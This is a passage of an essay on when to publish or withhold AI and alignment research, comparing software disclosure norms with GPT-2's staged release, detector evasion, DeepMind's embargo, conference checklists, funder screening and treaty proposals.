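AI researchers borrowed this custom in 2019, when OpenAI built GPT-2. OpenAI initially withheld the largest versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews, then released them in stages. It called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that critics drew on the same field when they argued that attackers could build their own models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

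Shevlane and Dafoe think software is an unusually favourable case for publication, because a programmer can often fix a flaw completely and the fix reaches users over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear technology is a worse case still, since learning how to build a uranium centrifuge doesn't make a country any better at building bomb shelters.

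AI misuse often exploits how people normally deal with each other, which is also hard to fix. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and most people wouldn't want to lose that trust.

Detection may not solve this, because attackers can practise against a detector. The researchers who built Grover, a system that writes fake news, also built a detector for its articles. When they removed the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, although training the detector further on such articles helped. A method for recognising unfamiliar inputs could have the same problem. If its code is released, an attacker can keep changing a malicious input until the method accepts it. This is a reason to withhold the working detector, but not necessarily the theorem or the ImageNet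 results.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will, on balance, help misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only effects on security, so the other benefits of publishing could still outweigh the harm. They also focus on deliberate misuse, though they think their analysis may extend to careless use.

The comparison with software is weaker still for an alignment result that might speed up AI. The maker of a flawed program wants to fix it, but an AI company that receives early warning of a capabilities gain will want to use it. The safeguard to wait for would also be a solution to alignment rather than a specific repair. That might take decades, so the software custom is no guide to when to publish.

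Their analysis also helps in deciding which part to withhold. A publication makes the most difference to people who could use it but couldn't discover it themselves. Code matters most to weaker groups, since a strong group can rebuild it from the paper, while a deep insight matters most to strong groups that would otherwise have narrowly missed it. Leaving out the code may therefore keep a method from amateurs for a while, but it will hardly slow the leading AI companies. Someone mainly worried about those companies has more reason to withhold the insight, which is closer to what MIRI did than to Wentworth's rule.

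### Rules in force

AI companies have commercial reasons to control what their researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The embargo is meant to protect the company's lead by letting it use a result immediately while its competitors wait. If the result is a safety method, the embargo also delays its use elsewhere.

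The main conferences ask authors about harm but rarely require them to withhold anything. In its 2025 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had discussed possible harms and what safeguards they had for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers could not reject a paper just for omitting code, unless the code was central to its contribution. Authors could therefore keep other code private, but they still had to convince reviewers that their results were right.

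The guidance also told authors that they didn't need to mention that a general method for training networks could help someone build a harmful model sooner. This is a sensible way to avoid pages of speculation, but it excuses authors from discussing the harm that worries many alignment researchers most. In 2025, ICML required each paper to include a statement about its impact and offered a ready-made sentence for authors who saw nothing to highlight. Whoever proved the theorem about prediction errors could have used that sentence in good faith.

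Funders can act earlier, while researchers are still choosing what to study. After the H5N1 dispute, the US government began checking whether some of the biology research it funded could be misused, instead of leaving the problem to journals. A broader version of that policy took effect in May 2025, though the White House ordered officials that same month to revise or replace it. The broader version encouraged but didn't require institutions to watch for computer models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

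Guest and colleagues suggest that public funders of alignment research ask applicants to explain in detail why a project would reduce risk, and then have critics attack the explanation. They worry that a large programme with vague aims would attract people who describe capabilities research as safety research. A critic who read a proposal to study prediction errors might notice their use for exploration years before there was a paper to withhold. The funder and applicant could then agree on which results to publish while the applicant could still choose another project.

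A treaty could apply the same rule to everyone. The treaty MIRI proposes would probably allow the theorem and the ImageNet test, but might prohibit an experiment showing that the same measure made general-purpose models much cheaper to train. The author would need to know whether the experiment was allowed before running it, because the treaty would restrict research as well as publication.

National laws alone would leave the unilateralist's curse in place between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if researchers defer to their governments, the government most optimistic about an activity is the most likely to allow it. A treaty is meant to prevent this, but it can't bind a country that doesn't sign, just as the vote at Columbia couldn't bind Joliot's laboratory in Paris.
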